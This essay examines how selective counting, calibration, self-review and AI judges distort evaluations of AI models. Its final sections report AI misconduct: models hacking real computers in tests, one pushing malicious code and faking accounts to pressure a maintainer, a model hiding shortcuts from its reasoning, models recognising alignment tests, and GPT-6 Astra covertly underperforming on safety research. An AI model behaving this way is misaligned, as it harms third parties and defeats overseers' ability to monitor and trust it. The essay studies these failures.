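Counting every attempt also changes the apparent cost of success. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom picked 68 conjectures that he thought were among the hardest and most interesting still open, and Adamczewski gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other models solved none. The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, so someone who saw only those might think an important open problem costs about $230 to solve. Counting the failures, Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000.

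They then ran GPT-6 Astra many more times with larger budgets, and it solved three more conjectures. One dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each of the five conjectures solved. This may still be cheap for results mathematicians had sought for decades.

The repeats also show that the model's chance of success varied between conjectures. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. It solved the 1931 problem in two of four attempts, and each of the remaining two in one of three. On 56 others, it failed in all 172 completed attempts. A single overall rate would be a poor guide to any of these groups. A user can't tell in advance which group a new problem belongs to, but if two or three attempts fail, it probably belongs with the 56 that the model never solved.

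A low success rate can be a remarkable result if the problems are hard enough. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had posed to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. It therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried and fully solved about 6%. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues note that five years earlier AI systems had trouble with simple school word problems.

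One of the most celebrated papers in the release proves a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out. Results in the release took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, but OpenAI says this one did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues suspect it took far more. A reader who combined the best result with the average computing time would be misled about both.

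### The best of ten private versions

Selection can also affect a published score that rests on thousands of judgements. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors, who compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the one they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were the main beneficiaries in the period the paper covers. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

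This gain can come from luck or from real differences between the versions. Suppose a company enters ten identical models, and each gets 3,000 votes against equally good opponents. Chance would typically move each score by about 6 points, so the best of the ten would come out about 10 points too high. To gain 100 points, the company needs versions whose true scores differ, with a standard deviation of about 65 points if they follow a normal distribution. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports experiments on the live site in which even a few private versions led to large gains.

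A company could fairly reply that if one version really is better, and the company releases that version, the version deserves its score. New votes will also gradually remove any part of the score that came from luck. These points support using the score to describe the released model, but readers also use the ranking to compare companies, and it may compare one company's best of ten versions with another's only attempt. If the two companies are equally good at building models, the one that tested ten versions will usually rank higher. The ranking would be easier to interpret if it showed how many versions each company had tested next to each score.

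### A count that favoured the machines

So far, counting every attempt has mostly made AI systems look less impressive than their best work. It can also do the opposite, as in forecasting. Metaculus, a website, runs tournaments in which AI programs and people estimate the probability of future events. Nobody knows the answers when the organisers set the questions, so a program can't have learned them in training, and the organisers can't favour questions it got right. Each forecast is judged against what happens.

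In the second quarter of 2025, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI programs by 20 points, according to Metaculus. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 11 to 29, where zero would mean equal accuracy. The programs had trailed by 11, 9 and 18 points in the previous three quarters, with no sign of catching up. These results counted every attempt, and they supported people who expected AI to stay behind.

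A year later, a different test gave a result more favourable to AI models. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. In July 2026 its organisers concluded that the models had probably caught up. Because the two tests used different human forecasters, they don't show how much the programs on Metaculus had improved.

An article that quoted only the models' worst forecasts from 2026, or only the programs' best forecasts from 2025, would have misled readers about how AI compared with people overall. The 2026 result does not prove that the models and the superforecasters were exactly equal. It also applies only to leading models, and someone who uses an average one should expect less accurate forecasts.

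### More code than software

A complete count can still mislead if it counts the wrong thing. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who took up AI tools with similar programmers who had not. Tools that complete lines of code led programmers to save 40% more changes. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own.

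A company could report that last figure for all its programmers and still give a wrong idea of what it gained. MIT Sloan reports that the same programmers started only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. Changes rose to 2.8 times their former number and releases to 1.3 times, so the number of releases per change fell by more than half. On four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

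These figures are consistent with AI writing each piece of code as well as a programmer would. The study attributes them to the other parts of the work, which people still have to do and which limit how much the whole process speeds up when code arrives faster. Anyone who wants to know how much more useful software AI produces should count the software that people use, and by that measure the gain so far is small.

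### Who sets the problems and who marks the answers

Within a few weeks, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems for First Proof and two of 68 for *FrontierMath Erdős*. Both figures include the failures, and the model was essentially the same, although Adamczewski and Bloom tested a pre-release version. The main difference is in the problems. First Proof used questions that mathematicians had already answered in at most 12 pages, while Bloom looked for questions that nobody had managed to answer. His test also required a formal proof that a computer could check, and he and Adamczewski accept that a model could find a correct argument but fail to write it in that form.

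Whoever picks the problems can therefore change the success rate a lot without hiding any failures. OpenAI's rate of about 9% in October was far below the 45% it had given in an earlier announcement, possibly because the earlier problems were easier. The choice of problems also matters when the people choosing have no product to sell. Before its June round, First Proof tried its problems on several ordinary models and kept ten, none of which those models had solved. This made each later success more impressive, but it also made the pass rate a poor estimate of how often a model can prove a small result that a mathematician needs, since some of those results will be easy.

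The rate also depends on what counts as a success. Of the 17 answers that passed in June, 12 needed minor revisions. Counting only the essentially flawless ones lowers the pass rate from 44% to 13%. Abouzaid and colleagues told referees not to mark a correct answer below "minor revisions" for bad writing or missing citations. Under this rule, three answers to one problem passed although they closely followed a published paper without properly crediting it. The organisers thought a journal would probably have rejected one of the three at once.

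In October the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers, seven were correct and four had adequate citations. First Proof's announcement doesn't give the number of answers that met both standards, but it must be between one and four.

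## Experiments on models that judge their own work

First Proof needed thirty experts to grade 39 answers, and most people who use a model don't have access to even one. They can more easily ask the model how sure it is, have it check its answer, or have another copy of the model grade the answer. Researchers have tested how well these methods work by comparing the model's judgments with results they established in some other way.

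### How sure a model says it is

A source is well calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns an 80% probability should be correct. Testing this requires an independent way to mark the answers. It also requires many answers, because a single right or wrong answer is consistent with almost any stated probability.

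Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on unsolved mathematics. They asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis (the study of curved spaces using calculus) that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state the chance for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. The team dropped 13 that were already solved or badly worded. The model solved nine of the other 87. A computer checked the proofs, though a few assume some geometric facts without proving them.

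| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 3 | 38% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90% | 0 | 0% |
| All | 87 | 62% | 9 | 10% |

If the forecasts had been accurate, the model would have solved about 54 problems. Researchers often summarize a table like this with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated chance and the success rate in each row, weighted by the number of problems in the row. Here the error is 51 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated source would score zero.

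The forecasts still contained some information. If you pick one solved and one unsolved problem at random, there is a 71% chance that the solved one had the higher forecast (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for random forecasts. The model gave a chance of success of 75% or more to four of the nine problems it solved, but to only 13 of the 78 it didn't. A forecast that high therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 in favour of success, which raises the chance of success from 10% to about 24%.

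In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found the same combination on easier tasks. Every model they tested overestimated how many of 1,140 short programming tasks it would complete, but most were better than chance at predicting which ones.

Some of the overconfidence about the conjectures probably comes from the model listing only problems to which it gave a probability of 50% or more. If its forecasts were partly guesswork, problems whose chances it overestimated were more likely to make the list, so the list would contain too many overestimates even if the forecasts were right on average. The nine successes are also weaker evidence than nine independent successes would be, because one argument settled two related conjectures and another settled three.

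After the test, a mathematician can correct the model's forecasts. If the model gives a similar conjecture an 85% chance, she can look at the table and expect a chance closer to three in eight. This estimate is rough because it comes from only eight problems, and the true rate could easily be 14% or 69%. Her reasoning isn't circular, because it relies on a record of which problems the model solved and not on the model's assessment of its own ability.

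### Calibration on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The team used the probability that each model assigned to each lettered option, rather than asking the model to state a number. Larger models were usually better calibrated. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse.

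The team also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. For each of many trivia questions, they had the model produce thirty answers, counted how many were right, and used the count in training. The largest models' predictions were then very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but they were often poorly calibrated, and mostly too low, on arithmetic, programming and story completion. The predictions improved when the team also trained the models on those subjects, so the models could learn to assess themselves on a subject if someone first marked their answers on it.

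Users of current chatbots normally see confidence as a stated number or a tone, and both tend to overstate how likely the answer is to be right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models guessed the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and stated the chance that the guess was close. The team calculated the true chances from official American life tables. On average, the models stated a 34% chance of being within one year, when the true chance was about 10%, and an 81% chance of being within twenty years, when the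 true chance was 92%.

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people make the same error. Because of this error, a user can't correct the figure for a particular answer by subtracting the average gap of nine points. That would be too small a correction for a hard question and would make the figure for an easy one worse.

Some later models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to fifteen models. Some questions needed careful calculation, and others were about facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The measure was the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options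 and always states 25% will score 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer who took the test. Five of the fifteen models did worse than a guesser who knew nothing and admitted it. One of these was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right 69% of the time but scored poorly on this measure because its confidence was so misleading.

A good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models a quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol answered 97% of the questions correctly and Gemini answered only 84% correctly. A preview version of the same Gemini model had tied for the best score on ConfidenceBench. Anthropic's Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol but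 stated only 89% confidence. The quiz was small, with 34 questions, each in three versions. Still, a user who sees "98%" beside an answer needs to know which model produced it and how that model did on similar questions.

Reasoning at length doesn't always help a model judge its own answers. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence that models state before and after they solve a problem. The confidence stated afterward was often more accurate, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on logic problems. Its calibration error on those problems rose from 34 points to 47, and its confidence became a poorer guide to which of its answers were right. A long written argument can apparently raise a model's stated confidence whether or not the argument is sound.

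*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The researchers examined the numbers that a network computes on the way to its output and found a pattern that tracked accuracy well. The models' stated confidence followed a different, almost unrelated pattern. When the researchers steered the stated confidence to match the accuracy pattern, it became much better calibrated. Training can also help. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method of training models on maths problems that also improved their calibration on science and trivia questions, though it didn't remove the error.

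### Looking for mistakes without new information

Even a badly calibrated model would be more useful if it could find and fix its own mistakes. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. After two reviews, GPT-3.5's score on school maths problems fell from 75.9% to 74.7%, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89%. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. The wrong options in those questions often look relevant, and asking for a review seems to have pushed the model towards them.

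Simple arithmetic shows why a review can do harm. Suppose a model is right a share p of the time. If a review spoils a share s of its right answers and fixes a share f of its wrong ones, its accuracy afterwards is:

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)f

The review therefore helps only if f/s is greater than p/(1 − p), a threshold that rises with the model's initial accuracy. GPT-4 started with 95.5% of its maths answers right, so a review would have had to be more than 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

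Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-review. Huang and colleagues found that some of these studies had used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right, so a review could never spoil a correct answer. When the answer key was used this way, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. But each question has five options, and replacing wrong answers with random guesses from the remaining options, up to twice per question, would have raised the score to about 88%, so nearly all the gain could have come from the answer key.

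A review also uses computing time that could go towards more answers. Huang and colleagues compared debate, in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticise each other's answers, with a simple majority vote. With nine answers per question, debate scored 83% on the maths problems and the vote scored 88.2%.

Newer work suggests that models can often recognise their own mistakes but don't correct them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how well models correct errors in their own output and in text from elsewhere. Most models, including Claude Sonnet 4, were worse at correcting their own errors. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error made a correction more likely. Since these words contain no information about the problem, the models must already have been able to find the error. The study links this weakness to training text with few examples of writers correcting themselves.

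### Review with a fresh context

If models overlook errors because they treat them as their own, showing the work to a separate copy of the model that took no part in producing it might help. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tried this on 100 difficult programming tasks. One agent proposed a change to a program. A second agent, built on the same model, read the change and the surrounding code, then estimated the chance that the change worked. This reviewer could look at any file but couldn't run the program. In another version, the team told the reviewer to search for bugs before giving its estimate.

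| Model | Changes that worked | Average estimate after ordinary review | Average estimate after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% |

In one task, an agent had to make a library catalogue return a new kind of book identifier. It added a single plausible line, but the change failed. The ordinary reviewer had given the change an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, after following the code further and noticing that a later step would leave the identifier out of the result.

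Across all the tasks, the benefit of these instructions depended on the model. They lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by about 11 points for changes that worked and 12 for changes that didn't, so a user could have got the same benefit by subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate. They lowered Claude's estimates by 8 points for changes that worked and 16 for changes that didn't, which suggests that Claude found real faults, although the difference could be due to chance.

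A favourable review was weak evidence that a change worked. The ordinary reviewers gave 72% of the failed changes an estimated chance of success of 70% or more. Even if they had rated every working change that highly, a favourable review would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.4 (1/0.72). About 28% of all the changes worked, so a favourable review could raise the chance of success from 28% to at most 35%. The bug-hunting reviewers gave high estimates to only 45% of the failures, so their ratio could be as high as 2.2, and the chance of success after a favourable review as high as 46%. A fresh copy told to look for bugs was therefore a better reviewer, but a change it approved was still more likely to fail than to work.

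Seeing the finished change may even have made the reviewers' estimates worse at separating successes from failures. For all three models, agents given only the task description and the original code did slightly better than the ordinary reviewers, though none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance.

None of these reviewers could run tests, which would have given them information that wasn't in the code. Carlini's agents could run tests when they built their compiler. Tools can help in other fields too. A chatbot that can only reread its brief has nothing to check a citation against, but one that can search court records can discover that the case doesn't exist. The result is only as good as the test or the records, as Sakana AI found when its system exploited a flaw in the evaluation code.

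### The case for AI judges

Much of what models produce has no simple test, so developers who want to compare thousands of summaries or chatbot answers often have a model grade them, as The AI Scientist's team did with papers. This is cheap; Kaddour and colleagues' ordinary code reviews cost about $0.23 each, and their bug searches $0.52. A model can also apply the same instructions to every answer and repeat a comparison as often as users like.

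In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 decide which of two chatbot answers was better. It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. But as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes, this early work also found that AI judges were influenced by the length and order of the answers and favoured their own answers.

An AI judge can agree with people on 80% of questions and still have a large bias. Suppose people compare models A and B on 100 questions and prefer each on 50. The judge agrees with them on 80 questions and, on the other 20, chooses A where people chose B, so A wins 70 to 30 in its judgments. If half of its disagreements had favoured B instead, it would have agreed with people just as often and correctly reported a tie.

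Researchers call a model's bias toward its own output self-preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested for it using summaries of news articles. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each chose between two unlabelled summaries, one of their own and one by another model or a person. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time, so the researchers averaged the results over both orders. All three models still tended to favour their own summaries. Two models can't each have written better summaries than the other, so at least one in any pair must have been biased.

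GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from others' 73.5% of the time. The team then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and found that the better a version was at this, the more it favoured them. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. This suggests that models favour their own work partly because they recognise it, though the team says the correlation alone doesn't prove it. The team also put false labels on the summaries. With one set of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries labelled as their own, but with another set the labels made no clear difference.

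### Separating bias from quality

A model that prefers its own answers may be right, since some models write better answers than others. One way to find out is to use questions with known answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) does this with tasks such as short programs, which researchers can check without a judge. A model that prefers its own working program to another model's broken one is judging well, so only a preference for its own broken program could be a sign of bias.

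A judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one isn't necessarily favoring itself, because the question may be too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for those of a similarly capable model. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one 40% of the time, and the other model's wrong answer 35% of the time on the same questions. Then only five percentage points of its error rate are due to self-preference, and the other 35 are due to the difficulty of the questions.

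When there are no known answers, researchers need another standard of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treated the scores of three other AI models as correct and measured how far a judge's scores for its own answers differed from them. This is practical, but any fault that all the models share, such as a preference for a certain style, would also affect the standard.

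Kaddour and colleagues' code reviews show how a real difference in quality can look like bias. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own changes an average 74% chance of working and Gemini's 51%. But GPT's changes worked 13 percentage points more often than Gemini's in the full experiment, so much of the 23-point gap may have been fair. Gemini also rated GPT's changes higher than its own, at 91% versus 72%. Both models were far too confident about both sets of changes, which self-preference can't explain.

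Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having judges score selections that models had made in a task with no correct answer, rather than texts. Without labels, the judges did not favour their own selections. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the team found that judges scored their own selections slightly lower than others'. With labels, judges gave higher scores to selections marked as their own and lower scores to those marked as someone else's, whether or not the labels were true.

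Developers can therefore reduce the bias with little effort by hiding who produced each answer. This may not be enough for ordinary text, because GPT-4 could often recognise its own summaries without a label. Using a different model as the judge would also help, but *Who Judges Matters* cites studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behaved like them.

### How people weigh the same evidence

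Human users also have biases when they judge a source by its output. Bovens and Hartmann's formula implies that a source should gain trust when it says something expected and lose it when it says something surprising. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people behave this way. Participants read about a person, such as a nurse named Michael, and rated his reliability from 0 to 10. They then read a claim by him and rated him again. Some read that drinking plenty is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and others read that valium is.

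An expected claim raised the rating by about half a point, and an unexpected one lowered it by about 1.1 points. When the team repeated the experiment with new participants, the rise appeared again, but the fall was too small to distinguish from no change. In a larger experiment, the team didn't mention reliability. Participants read a claim, then rated how convincing an unrelated second claim by the same person was. The second claim scored about 0.6 points higher on the same scale if the first had been expected.

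Nobody in these experiments found out whether any claim was true. The effects were modest, and the sources were fictional people, so the results may not apply exactly to chatbots. But they suggest that a chatbot can gain some trust just by producing plausible text.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), participants read a language model's answers and explanations and judged how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then changed the explanations so that the wording expressed more doubt when the model's internal confidence was lower. Participants' estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This works only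 if the model's internal confidence reliably indicates accuracy, so someone has to test that before users can rely on the wording.

A user may also have to allow for outputs she hasn't seen. In *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), participants estimated an unknown number after seeing only some of the evidence, selected according to whether it agreed with their first impression. They could have allowed for the missing pieces, but many just averaged the ones they saw. Further versions of the experiment suggested that many participants hadn't thought of the missing evidence. A person who plays one good browser game may also never wonder how many bad ones the developer threw away. Fewer of Enke's participants made the mistake when the calculation was simpler, so players might do better if developers listed the number of attempts beside the game.

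## When developers use a model to help assess that model

Before a company releases an AI model, it normally tests the model and publishes the results in a report called a system card. Compared with a lawyer who asks a chatbot to check a brief, the company has more staff for this work and can see the model's failures as well as its successes. But it gives much of the work to AI, often to the model being tested or a closely related one.

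Anthropic reported in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff working under time pressure had used the model extensively to debug the code for its own evaluations and analyse the results. OpenAI's staff had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex in much the same way. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developer's, could use such work to influence the tools meant to measure it, but didn't consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6.

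Models also comment on their developers' conclusions. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Claude's opinion of a long argument about Claude is much harder to check than a repaired evaluation, which an engineer can check by running it. Anyone who could check that opinion could also judge the argument without Claude.

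### Half a billion transcripts

Developers use models for this work mainly because there is so much of it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

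Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company looked for such cases. Staff first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. They used agents because there were so many transcripts and they wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff found these in August, while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and identified a fourth incident among them.

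Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

At one minute per transcript, a person working full time would need about 77 years to read 9.2 million transcripts. Reading a random sample probably wouldn't have helped either. If each of the four incidents took up one transcript, a sample of 100,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them.

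People can still check some of Claude's work by reading the transcripts in which it reports an incident and a sample of those it cleared. If they read 300 of the cleared transcripts and find no mistakes, they can be fairly confident that Claude misjudged fewer than 1% of them. But 1% of 9.2 million is 92,000, and Anthropic was looking for a handful of incidents. Spot-checks can show that a reviewer is often wrong, but they are very unlikely to reveal that it missed one rare and serious case.

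A more useful test is whether the reviewer finds cases that people already know about. Claude found all four known incidents. A reviewer that catches half of all such incidents would do this only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), so the result is some evidence that Claude catches more than half. The evidence is weaker than this suggests because AI agents originally found three of the four, and those three may be the sort that models notice easily. Claude may also miss the same things as the Claude models it reviews, which is a separate problem from the bias that AI judges often show towards their own output.

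### A model's opinion of its own constitution

Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a document that describes the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors, and the acknowledgements credit them with feedback on drafts and, in many cases, with first-draft text. Claude models also use the constitution to write training examples and rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later models on the results. If a later model approves of the constitution, it is approving of a text that earlier models helped to write, after training on examples they helped to produce.

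Anthropic has a reason to want a model to endorse its constitution, even if the endorsement proves nothing. Askell and colleagues think that values imposed from outside are likely to be "brittle" and crack under pressure, while values that a model has examined and endorsed will be more robust. They may be right, but a model trained on the constitution would probably say it endorsed the document whichever kind of values it had, so its stated endorsement doesn't show whether the training worked.

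Suppose, for illustration, that models endorse the constitution after 98% of training runs that instil the intended values and 90% of runs that don't. An endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.09 in favour of the intended values. An objection is more informative, with a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of failure, because it occurs in 10% of the failed runs and 2% of the successful ones. It could also mean that the constitution contains a mistake, which staff could look for by reading the passage the model objected to.

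Anthropic similarly writes in the current version of the constitution that it doesn't treat Claude's endorsement of the document as strong evidence that it got things right, because training on the document shapes that endorsement. It still wants to know where Claude disagrees, and says that its decisions could change as a result. Askell and colleagues had already asked for such disagreement in January, writing that they would like more formal ways of finding out what Claude thinks.

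Even a specific and thoughtful comment can be hard to interpret. An unofficial summary of the constitution and of models' reactions to it, also called *Claude's Constitution*, quotes one from Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic introduced in 2026. The model agreed with the principle that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and reported "something like an internal pull toward hedging and refusal". This may describe the model accurately. But the constitution criticises help that is "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt", so the model may only have been restating what it learned in training. Researchers could find out more by counting how often it refuses harmless requests.

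Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, calls the general problem the "credibility trap" when discussing what AI systems say about their inner states. If developers train a system to deny being conscious, its denials may be mere compliance. If they train it to express uncertainty or to claim consciousness, those statements are suspect for the same reason.

Petruzella doesn't conclude that people should ignore such statements. People rely on chatbots for facts, argue with them and accept their corrections, so he thinks it inconsistent to dismiss everything chatbots say about themselves. He considers the objection that facts and inner states are different, and finds it less decisive than it first appears. But the difference matters a great deal when assessing a model, because researchers can compare its factual answers and stated probabilities with the truth, but have no comparable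 way to check whether it really endorses a document. Petruzella's case for hearing a system out works better for criticism. If Claude points out that two passages of the constitution conflict, staff can compare the passages without trusting Claude.

A model's statements about its values can also differ from its behaviour. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and some safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model's actions went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. For example, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

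AISI later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). When researchers asked the model separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. But it attacked no less often when they told it the target was a real person with no connection to the test. If they had asked only about its values, they would have expected it to behave better than it did.

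### How training can spoil a report

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for signs of misbehaviour. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

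Such a penalty encourages a model both to take fewer shortcuts and to stop writing about the ones it takes, since either avoids the penalty. Someone who looked only at the reasoning would have seen a 61% improvement and couldn't have told how much of it was real. They would have missed about one shortcut in nine before the penalty and more than one in three after it.

Suppose the model takes a shortcut on one task in five both before and after the penalty, and never mentions a shortcut it didn't take. If its reasoning mentions no shortcut, the chance that it took one anyway is about 2.7% before the penalty and 8.3% after, a threefold increase. Because 8.3% is still below the overall rate of 20%, reasoning that mentions no shortcut is still evidence that the model didn't take one, but weaker evidence than before.

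Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. It is not the only company to have made the mistake. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August disclosures, Mowshowitz says in one heading that the company exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

The same thing can happen to any evidence that a developer also uses as a training target, including behavioural tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies report scores on various tests of alignment, meaning how closely a model's aims match what its developers intend. She thinks it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game these tests.

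### When the model recognises the test

A model can also do well on an alignment test because it suspects it is being tested. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that it gave a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 an alignment evaluation, and that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in one.

Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test cases. If the cases are like ordinary use, its true rate of bad behaviour is very probably below 0.3%. Now suppose it suspected a test in 960 of them, and it always behaves well when it suspects one. Those 960 cases are then the kind of no-lose test Titelbaum described, and they provide no evidence about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Only the other 40 provide that evidence, and 40 good results are consistent with a rate of bad behaviour as high as 7%. Even those 40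 may not be typical, because they are the cases that looked least like tests.

That is the worst case. A model may consider that it is in a test and still do what it would have done anyway. If it raises the possibility just as often in ordinary use, the test results may also be a good guide to its ordinary behaviour. The 96% figure shows that Mythos 5.2's good behaviour has a second possible explanation, which the same test can't rule out, but it doesn't show that the model was hiding anything.

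A model that suspects it is in a simulation might also behave worse, because it may attack a real computer that it thinks is part of the exercise. The instructions in Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents encouraged that belief. A developer could reasonably argue that such a model would be more careful if it knew the computer was real. In Mythos 5's case, AISI's replay is evidence against this argument, because telling the model that the target was real made no difference. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay but said more often that they were being tested, so they may have better values or may only be better at recognising tests.

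Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". METR had raised the same concern about Opus 4.6 earlier in the year. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from that model was very low, although it found several steps of the argument weak. Its agreement rested partly on the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident. Ordinary use is good evidence in this respect because most of it doesn't look like an alignment test, but it can't reveal harm that nobody noticed, and it is available only after release.

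### Safety research that finds nothing

Models increasingly do safety research, including work that developers use to assess other models. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research without disclosing it. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

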